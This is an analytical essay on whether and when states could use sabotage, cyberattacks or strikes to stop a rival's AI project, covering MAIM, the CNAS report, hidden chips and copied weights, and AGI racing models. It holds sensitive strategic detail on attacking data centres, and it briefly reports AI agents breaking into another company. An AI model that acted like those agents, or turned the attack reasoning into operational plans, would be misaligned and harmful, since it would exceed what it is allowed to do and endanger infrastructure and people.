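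Fearon may well be right, but the premise is about what China's leaders would believe. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

Delaney's premise may also be stronger than necessary, since China might act over a smaller loss than the one it describes. In 1994 the United States prepared to bomb Yongbyon over a handful of possible North Korean bombs, which did not threaten America's survival as a great power. However, China would need a much stronger reason than the United States had, because North Korea could not then have destroyed an American city, while the United States could destroy every Chinese city.

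### Whether China would attack

The case for expecting an attack rests on the commitment problem, which is that nothing could hold the United States to a promise to leave China alone once the United States had a decisive advantage. To get around this, Delaney suggests training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits.

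His list of possible attacks runs from the mildest to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of models
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
- small nuclear strikes on AI facilities
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a wide area

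He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China puts the loss it fears at 100 units and the harm from a war at 300, and that an attack has an even chance of preventing the loss. Attacking then makes sense only if China believes the chance of war is below one in six. A hidden cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on American soil almost certainly would not.

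The milder attacks may achieve too little, though. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that an attacker would have too many targets, unreliable intelligence about them, and no obvious moment to act.

On the number of targets, Delaney replies that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Each side may be right about a different aim, since a state would have to attack only a few sites to delay the largest training projects by six months, but very many to end another country's AI industry. The attacker also has more room for error than it would against a nuclear arsenal, because missing one data centre would not lead to the loss of one of its cities. But even a perfect attack on data centres would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact.

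The more serious objection seems to be that there is no obvious moment to act. AI projects grow gradually, so a country may add chips and enlarge its training runs without ever doing anything that looks like a reason for war. The suggested red line is the point at which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, but that change is also gradual. In 1994, by contrast, American officials had a definite event to respond to when North Korea unloaded its reactor.

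Delaney's account of the debate draws on a published reply to the critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. They argue that vague limits still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none ever would. They also argue that a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate after each one.

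Those answers work best if progress is slow. Escalating one step at a time takes a state months, and it would be escalating because it feared it had only months left. A secret attack is also hard to use as a warning, because the victim has to know who did it and why.

China may also hold back because it expects to catch up. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and spies might steal the weights of a better model. If China did catch up, the United States would have no decisive advantage for it to prevent. But China is short of advanced chips, and a stolen model is less useful to a country that can't run many copies of it.

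Delaney also observes that physical attacks on civilian AI projects lie far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Attacks in March 2026 weakened that point a little. On 1 March, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain suffered damage soon afterwards, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. But the war was already under way, and neither side was trying to stop the other from developing superintelligence. The attacks make data centres look more like ordinary military targets, but they don't make it any safer to bomb one in a nuclear-armed country at peace.

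Delaney gives the second premise an overall probability of about 60 per cent. That seems high, because the premise requires a six-month delay to American AI, and the attacks China is most likely to risk are the least likely to cause one.

### Whether the United States would give way

He also gives the third premise about 60 per cent. Most Americans don't much want their country to dominate the world through AI, and they would want to avoid a nuclear war. China might also make backing down easier by accepting limits on its own projects. It would almost have to, since sabotaging American AI while racing ahead with its own would invite retaliation.

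American leaders might still refuse, because giving in under attack would look weak or because they thought China was bluffing. China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them. The United States could also try to continue under attack by moving its chips into hardened underground sites or spreading a model's training across many locations. Delaney expects this to be slow and expensive, which might give China the time it wanted.

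Multiplying the three probabilities gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

so Delaney puts the chance that MAIM restrains the United States at about one in four. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each figure were ten percentage points lower the answer would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher it would be 39 per cent.

His figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. For every three cases in which the threat works, there are two in which China attacks American AI and the United States carries on. Many of those cases would stop well short of nuclear war. The calculation is also crude, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fight, and the United States might give way to the threat alone. Even so, a policy meant to prevent a war should probably have better odds.

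Whether someone should want MAIM to work depends on which of the two fears they hold. Delaney compares a nuclear war set off by MAIM, a long joint slowdown brought about by MAIM, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks developers have almost no chance of controlling superintelligence without a long pause might accept the bombing of some data centres to get one. People who mainly fear Chinese power would prefer the United States to protect its data centres and win the race.

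### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

In MAIM, the country that is behind attacks the leader. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash instead found preventive war over AGI unlikely overall, and more likely to be waged to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

This is the reverse of what MAIM predicts, but there are good reasons for it. A country with AGI knows what AGI can do, while a country without it has to guess and may be attacking an opponent that is about to become much stronger. The country with AGI might also use it to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation. In the inequality s × H > C, the leader has a better chance of success (s), less doubt about the harm it is avoiding (H) and perhaps less to lose by attacking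 (C).

History gives some support to their low overall estimate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the nuclear monopoly it held from 1945 to 1949, and it later decided against attacking China's nuclear plants. It held back both times even though the power of nuclear weapons was beyond dispute, which is not yet true of superintelligence.

### The CNAS report

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered an attack by the United States. Stokes had worked on national security in the Obama White House. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing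 AGI.

The United States is only months ahead of China, and he thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China in the lead. He wants the US government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have to choose which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and estimate how likely the attack would be to start a general war.

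Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the former official as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" but that bombing them "would cross a major threshold". According to the French technology site Developpez.com, he also calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

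At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That would at least address the RAND researchers' complaint about timing. His report acknowledges that timing is difficult, because its four phases may run together if nobody can see AGI arriving.

Most of the publicity was about bombing. Typical headlines, such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), were accurate but left out that Stokes had asked for a planning exercise and listed several other options. The exercise would not be very new, since RAND already runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants act out a White House meeting of senior officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

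William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centres because of how China might use them "the height of recklessness". According to the Taiwanese news site SETN, Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would respond by firing missiles at the American mainland as well as at American forces in Asia. Hu does not speak for the government, but any American planner would have to assume he might be right.

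Much of the CNAS report suggests that a strike would gain less than its supporters expect. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to apply it to particular tasks and do so more cheaply than by other means. He also finds that AGI is not yet the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If China did develop AGI first, he recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal it, though he admits that American intelligence has not organised itself for that kind of espionage for decades. A government that expected to steal the technology successfully would have little reason to bomb a rival's project, unless it feared the technology itself.

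| Proposal | Whose project | What would trigger an attack | Most forceful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Anyone's, including the enforcers' own | More computing power than a treaty allows | Air strike, accepting some risk of nuclear war |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | A rival great power's | A bid for sole control of superintelligence | Strikes on data centres and their power supply |
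| CNAS, 2026 | China's | China about to develop AGI, or first to have it | Strikes on data centres |

Yudkowsky's trigger is the only one an inspector could measure. The others depend on a government's judgement of what a rival intends and how far along it is. American intelligence agencies had to make the same kind of judgement about North Korea's first bombs, and they did not agree.

### What might override caution

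Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why nuclear-armed states would hesitate to use force against a rival's AI project. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and most politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. Bombing might, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as training a computer model. A reactor that makes plutonium is much easier to present as a threat.

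In their account, governments' disbelief about superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely but also leads them to neglect the risk of losing control. Warnings that persuade a government to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make it more careful with its own projects and more frightened of everyone else's. Believing in superintelligence makes a government want to win the race, and it gives rivals a reason to attack if they share that belief and can see what the government is building.

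One thing that might overcome the hesitation is clear evidence that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But Kennedy had photographs of missile sites, and Khrushchev could end the crisis by shipping the missiles home. A government would find it harder to prove that such an intelligence explosion was under way, and harder still to confirm that its rival had stopped one.

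The other is a war that starts for different reasons. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war, and Delaney adds that attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. This is probably the most likely way for a great power's data centres to come under attack, because the governments would already be fighting and neither would have to decide that an AI model was worth starting a war over.

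## When an AI project could no longer be stopped by force

North Korea became harder to disarm in steps over about 25 years, and most of those steps have some counterpart in AI. The AI steps would come in a different order because the United States and China, which have the largest AI projects, already had nuclear weapons when those projects began.

| Possible point of no return | North Korean counterpart | Would force still work? | Could outsiders see it pass? |
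|---|---|---|---|
| The host state has nuclear weapons | The arsenal of 2017 | Probably, but at a terrible risk | Yes |
| The owner scatters, buries or hides its chips | The secret centrifuge plants | Partly, depending on how many chips the attacker finds | They could see buildings, but not their use |
| The owner has trained a capable model and copied its weights | The plutonium leaving the pond in 2003 | Not against the model, but still against the chips that run it | Almost certainly not |
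| The weights or methods become public | None | Only by attacking chips everywhere | Yes for weights, rarely for methods |
| AI gives its owner new weapons or defences | The first bombs | Less and less | Partly |

### A host with nuclear weapons

Yongbyon was exposed to attack for most of the time North Korea spent building the bombs that would later protect the country. American and Chinese AI projects have never been exposed in that way.

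In a chapter of RAND's volume on the AGI race, Fearon explains why even a weak state gains so much from nuclear weapons. A state without them generally has to defeat an enemy's army before it can devastate the enemy's population, but a nuclear state can devastate that population at once, even while losing the war. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but it no longer needs an ally to deter an invasion. If it could get enough chips, it could run an AI project protected by the same nuclear deterrent.

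In such an auction the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one, so nuclear weapons protect some things better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a rival's data centres has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a project that threatens 100 units of harm, and that a nuclear war would do 2,000 units. The attack makes sense only if the risk of it causing a nuclear war is below 2.5 per cent, and no adviser could guarantee a risk that low. But a government that expected the project to end its independence might put the harm at 1,000 units, and could then accept a risk of up to 25 per cent.

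The United States and China have therefore probably already passed the point where either could openly attack the other to stop an AI project without unacceptable consequences. This holds only as long as neither government thinks losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war.

An attacker would also risk having a conventional missile strike mistaken for a nuclear one, because early-warning systems cannot tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. The AI policy researcher Pimpale warns in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a missile attack on them might therefore look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders.

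Nuclear weapons protect less well against sabotage that nobody can trace, because a state cannot punish an attacker it has not identified. They also do not always deter an enemy who is already at war. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its airfields, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons.

A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector is much more exposed to attack. Its attacker would face a decision closer to Israel's when it bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, because the target would be a known building and the likely retaliation would be limited. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, lists Saudi Arabia, Oman and Malaysia among the places where companies and governments are investing in large data centres. Hosting American companies did not protect the United Arab Emirates from attack in March 2026.

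### Scattered, buried or hidden chips

The biggest AI sites are about as easy to find as a reactor. The institute describes them as large, fixed and expensive, and dependent on power, water and data lines that an attacker could hit instead. Training a model can take more than 100,000 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 draws roughly 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip including cooling. (The institute's article gives the figure as 150,000 megawatts, which must be an error.) One planned campus in Texas would draw 11 gigawatts, enough to power about seven million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each.

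A 150-megawatt load would be difficult to hide in one place but easier to hide if split up. The institute puts an ordinary data centre at 20 megawatts or more, so eight ordinary-looking buildings could hold 100,000 chips. The owner would need very fast links between them, and training would probably run less efficiently. The owner could also bury the chips. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock would protect the chips, but the site would still need a power supply from outside and a way to release heat.

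Suppose a project has six months of training left when an attacker destroys 60 per cent of its chips. The other 40 per cent need 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 months to do the same work, so the attack gains nine months. In general, destroying a share f of the chips stretches a remaining time T to

T / (1 − f)

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to finish with six months left | Time to finish with one month left |
|---|---|---|
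| 20% | 7.5 months | 1.25 months |
| 60% | 15 months | 2.5 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 10 months |

An early attack achieves more than a late one, as with reactors. The formula assumes that the project has saved its partly trained model somewhere safe and never replaces the destroyed chips. If it replaces them after r months, while training is still going on, the delay is only f × r. With 60 per cent of the chips destroyed and replacements after four months, the delay is 2.4 months instead of nine. The owner might shorten it further by taking over chips that were serving customers.

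A partly successful attack achieves much more against an AI project than against a nuclear arsenal. North Korea would still have several usable bombs if an attacker missed a tenth of its warheads, whereas a project left with a tenth of its chips would need ten times as long to do the same work. Hiding chips therefore limits the delay an attack can cause but does not prevent it. If the owner has hidden 40 per cent of its chips, an attack can stretch six months of work to fifteen at most.

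It is much harder for outsiders to learn what the chips are doing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a commercial data centre. Cloud companies do not list their clients or say where they run each client's work, and they can move that work between sites. North Korea put its first known centrifuge hall inside a building that outsiders had already identified as something else. A government could similarly hide an AI project in almost any large data centre.

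### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran's drones hit the two Amazon sites in the Emirates directly on 1 March 2026, while debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. Banks, businesses and consumer services in the region suffered serious disruption. RUSI called the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

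Amazon reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and further damage from water used to fight fires, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It cannot restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026).

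Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain the damage spanned several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment.

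Drones had therefore put a whole cloud region out of action for more than six months, while most of its users carried on elsewhere. An AI developer could probably move its model elsewhere too, but not its training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Haranas quotes the head of an Amazon partner company as saying that such capacity is already scarce.

The strikes are weak evidence about whether force could stop AI development, because Iran was not trying to stop it. RUSI thinks Iran probably aimed to harm the Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life, and perhaps hurt military users, though it probably did not know whether there were any. There is no public sign that anyone was training a leading model at these sites. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure, so its losses in the Gulf hardly affected its total capacity.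 An attacker trying to slow Amazon's growth would have to hit its campuses in the United States.

### Copies of the weights

A trained model is a file. If it has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up one byte, the file's size is

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the investor Tunguz lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 2.8 terabytes at the same precision. Sending one terabyte over a line that carries ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. Destroying the site where a model was trained does not destroy the model if there is a copy anywhere else.

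The closest North Korean counterpart came in 2003, when the country moved its plutonium out of the pond where it was known to be stored. But a developer can also duplicate weights at almost no cost, which North Korea could not do with plutonium. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten copies, the chance of destroying them all would be only 35 per cent, and the owner could make ten more the same afternoon. Copying would be harder for a thief, because moving several terabytes out of a laboratory might set off alarms, according to Pimpale.

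A project can also pass this point before training ends. Developers save partly trained versions of a model, so if the site is attacked, they may lose only the work done since the last save.

Unlike a hidden bomb, hidden model weights are useless without chips to run them. Five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could just hold a one-terabyte model, and a few more could run it comfortably. No bombing campaign could find every group of ten chips in a large country, but bombing could reduce how many copies of the model run at once. If each copy needed ten chips, a country that lost 90,000 of its 100,000 chips could run 1,000 copies instead of 10,000.

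Pimpale thinks that by the time a government is desperate enough to bomb data centres, it will probably be too late, because an attack only impedes new training and existing models are relatively cheap to run. But the Modern War Institute says that serving a finished model to its users takes about half as much power as a training site. Both can be true, because the cost and power required grow with the number of copies running. Pimpale's conclusion holds if the danger is something a single copy could do, such as helping to design a weapon. If the danger comes from an enormous number of copies working as researchers, force could still limit it, but the attacker would have to keep destroying chips for as long as the danger lasted.

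Outsiders would almost certainly not notice when an AI project passed this point. Satellites detected trucks at Yongbyon in January 2003, but they cannot detect a file being copied. North Korea also had trouble persuading people that it had reprocessed its fuel. A developer that claimed to have hidden copies would be much easier to believe, and a sensible attacker would assume such copies existed even if the developer said nothing.

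### Public weights and methods

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and nobody can recall every copy. North Korea's program has no real counterpart. It helped Syria build a reactor, but it never made its plutonium available to anyone who wanted it. Publication is also the easiest of these points to observe, because it happens on a known date.

How soon public models match private ones matters to an attacker. For a given model with downloadable weights, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The research group Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them by the length of task they can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight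 of which have private questions.

| Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best model, which is Chinese, and 177 days for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 months on private ones |

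The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model in Raschka's figures, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The true lag may be longer than he estimates, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The larger gap on private benchmarks also suggests that public scores somewhat overstate the abilities of open models.

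Most of these lags are shorter than the nine-month delay that the attack caused in the earlier example. If open models kept improving at the same rate, then by the time the leader finished its delayed training, anyone with enough chips could run a better model than the leader had on the day of the attack. The attack would have delayed one project without stopping the technology from advancing elsewhere. That might satisfy a government worried about a particular rival, as long as the rival had too few chips to make much use of the public models, but it wouldn't help a government that feared the AI itself.

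Followers might also slow down if the leader stopped, since some of them learn from it. Pimpale cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories had tried to copy its Claude models by training their own on Claude's answers. The lag measured today may therefore poorly predict how quickly others would advance after a successful attack.

Methods spread less visibly than weights. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. After OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems at length before answering, other companies used the same technique in their next models. Bombing could not have removed that knowledge, just as an attack in 1994 could not have removed what North Korea's scientists knew about reprocessing.

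### Weapons and defences made with AI

North Korea's bombs came to protect the programme that produced them. AI might similarly protect its owner, though a rival with nuclear weapons would be the hardest to protect against, if AI could do so at all.

Fearon thinks AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, because it would have to make possible either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both very unlikely. In a disarming strike, the attacker must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy, so any forecast of success rests on untested assumptions.

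The target can also make the attacker's task harder. It can add decoys, cut its command system off from outside networks and choose its moves by tossing a coin, since even a highly intelligent attacker cannot predict the result without information it lacks. A colleague suggested to Fearon that countries worried about their submarines could put them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not hunt them. If a shield could stop every missile, the target could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country along drug trafficking routes.

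Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If they can assume it has any power the laws of physics allow, no defence is good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. He finds it more productive to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but that the equipment has always cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the defender would spend a tenth as much. Pimpale forecasts a smaller saving, about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which in this example would only bring the interceptor's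 price down to the missile's. He thinks a country with a large enough lead could then build what it needed in two to five years.

His list includes radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and interceptors in orbit. He prices a shield of 100,000 interceptors, each weighing a tonne, like this:

- launch: 100,000 × 1,000 kg × $100 per kg = $10 billion
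- interceptors: 100,000 × $100,000 = $10 billion

The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could easily afford $20 billion. The result depends heavily on cheap launches, because at today's price of about $1,600 a kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. By Pimpale's estimate, this shield could stop ten missiles fired in quick succession from one place, so stopping all the missiles from a submarine that carries 16 would take 160,000 interceptors.

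The tenfold saving is also hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration, mostly desk work. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. He argues that components would get cheaper too, which is plausible, but many of the remaining costs are for materials and manual work.

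Missile defence matters so much to his case because it can stop missiles that the attack fails to destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance at each of four tasks: preventing a launch on warning, and destroying every silo, every truck and every submarine. If the tasks are independent, the attacker has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at all four. If a missile shield then has a 90 per cent chance of stopping everything that survives, the chance that any warhead gets through falls from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent.

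Pimpale has a good answer to the objection that such a strike would cost too much, but a weaker one to Fearon's objection that nobody could be sure it would work. AI might make the shield cheap, but no president could find out beforehand whether the real risk was 2 per cent or 40. Pimpale concedes that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable. Fearon's argument is more convincing for the next few years, when nobody will have built this equipment. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the target responds, and Pimpale may be right that a country far behind in AI would respond too slowly.

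If he is right, attacks on data centres stop being useful once the leader has the military equipment that its AI helped to design. Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing that point approach, since nobody can put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unseen. However, Pimpale suggests that the leader might disguise orbiting weapons, for example as data centres in space.

AI could make a project harder to attack even if it didn't undermine nuclear deterrence. The project's owner would need to defend only a few dozen sites, and Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional fighting. A state without nuclear weapons might also use AI to gain its first serious means of retaliation, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks on an enemy's power grid. This could deter an attack on its data centres, much as the guns facing Seoul deterred an attack on Yongbyon. But the state would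 have trouble proving that it had this ability. North Korea can show a missile in a parade and still use it later, but a method of cyberattack loses much of its value once the intended victim knows about it and can fix the flaw.

### What would count as a test

North Korea's government chose when to hold its first nuclear test but could not have kept the explosion secret. Outsiders learned something about the design even from the disappointing yield.

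AI has no obvious equivalent. On the index that Raschka uses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 in early December 2026, and the best open model scored 337. Nobody can say what score a model would need before it could run AI research by itself or find another country's submarines. The index also covers only publicly available models, so a laboratory could pass any given score months before outsiders learned of it.

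A model's release might serve as something like a test, but the developer chooses the date and may already have copied the weights and started on the next version. A striking achievement, such as a scientific discovery or a new weapon, would prove one ability but leave others in doubt. Accidents can reveal more than a developer intended, but a government could hardly plan around them. Outsiders learned what OpenAI's agents could do in July 2026 partly because the agents had broken into another company.

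Changes in how a laboratory uses its chips might be a better sign. If a company abruptly stopped selling access to its best model and moved most of its computing power to its own research, customers would notice and intelligence agencies would want to know why. But the reason could be innocent, such as a chip shortage or a fault in the model. Measuring computing power directly is easier. Pimpale points out that computing power is also easier to regulate, although what matters for weapons is what the trained model can do.

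In his chapter of the RAND volume, Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble predicting progress towards AGI and monitoring it precisely. He thinks the decision to attack depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. In October 2006 the Americans could check North Korea's announcement against radioactive debris in the air. A president who heard that a Chinese laboratory had reached AGI would probably have to decide based on a spy's report, test scores, or the laboratory's own claim.

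## How an approaching point of no return changes what states do

Nobody can say exactly when it will become too late to stop an AI project by force, so governments would have to act on a guess. A builder that thinks the moment is near has reasons to hurry, hide its work and harden its sites, since it expects to be safe afterwards. Its rival has a reason to attack while an attack can still succeed, even if the evidence is poor.

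### Attack now or wait a year

Suppose a government is watching a rival's AI project. An attack would stop the project at a cost of 30 units, whether it came this year or next. There is a 40 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, in which case it would do the watcher 100 units of harm. By next year the watcher will know. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the watcher can still attack next year, it should wait. It will then attack only if the project proves dangerous, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 units, compared with 30 if it attacks now. But if the project will pass its point of no return before then, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, and attacking now is better.

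Usually the watcher will be unsure. Let q be the chance that the project is dangerous, b the chance the watcher gives to the point passing before next year, H the harm and C the cost of an attack. The watcher attacks now if

q(bH + (1 − b)C) > C

| Believed chance that the point passes before next year | How likely the danger must be to justify attacking now |
|---|---|
| 0% | No likelihood is high enough |
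| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

The watcher will go to war on weaker evidence when the deadline seems closer. If q, the chance that the project is dangerous, is 40 per cent, the watcher attacks once b, its estimate of the chance that it can't wait, exceeds about 64 per cent, even if that estimate is wrong. If the watcher could have waited, it has lost 30 units instead of an expected 12, and there is a three in five chance that the project it attacked was harmless.

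People playing officials in RAND's Day After AGI exercises reasoned similarly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

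The builder's precautions can make an attack more likely. Hurrying raises b. If the builder hides the project, the watcher will learn nothing more by waiting a year, so even a small chance that the point will pass tips it towards attacking. But hiding protects the builder if it makes an attack likely enough to fail. In the example, the watcher would no longer attack if it thought its chance of success was below 75 per cent. Hardening protects the builder in the same way once it is finished, but while an underground data centre is still being dug, the watcher can see that its chance to attack is running out, as Israel could with Fordow.

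Contributors to RAND's volume on the AGI race disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. In the two-year example, openness clearly helps because it gives the watcher a reason to wait, but speed leaves the watcher less time to use what it learns.

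The fear of a deadline may also be mistaken. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders think such a moment is close. If they came to think so, they could still order an attack, even if Mazarr is right about the technology.

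### The "suicide region"

Fear of coming second can also make a country deploy AI that it thinks may cause a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equal players racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it does what its makers intend, and D the harm that each player suffers if it doesn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

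- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With V at 100, I at 10 and π at one half (invented values), the payoffs look like this:

| Harm to each player from a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy |
|---|---|---|
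| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | −50 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 |

Going first is always 40 units better, even when it has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the suicide region. When D is 100, the region runs from 20, where going first starts to beat coming second, to 120, where deploying becomes worthwhile in itself. When D is 1,000, it runs from 20 to 1,020, so a worse disaster enlarges the region. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more cautious the country becomes.

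A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D(π_self − π_rival)

If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's has only a 40 per cent chance, and D is 1,000, the premium adds 100 units to the gain from going first. An accident that convinced both players that D was larger could therefore speed up the race.

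All this depends on each player being certain that the other will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that holding back brings a probability h that the rival holds back too, leaving both at zero. Going first is then better only if

πV − I > h(1 − π)D

With D at 1,000, h has to be below 8 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal once a player thinks there is even a small chance that its rival will also hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that no country is guaranteed to race, and that each is much less likely to if its opponent refrains. It found that states were not yet in such a race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had public weights.

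Tan's assumption is more plausible near the end of a race than at the start. He expects reliable monitoring to calm both players while neither is close to AGI, since each can see that it has time for safety work. But a player that learns through monitoring that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. To prevent this, he suggests guaranteeing the second player a share of the prize. In the example with D at 100, the share would have to be about 45 per cent to delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for both players together. It's hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing promising that much, or believing the other's promise.

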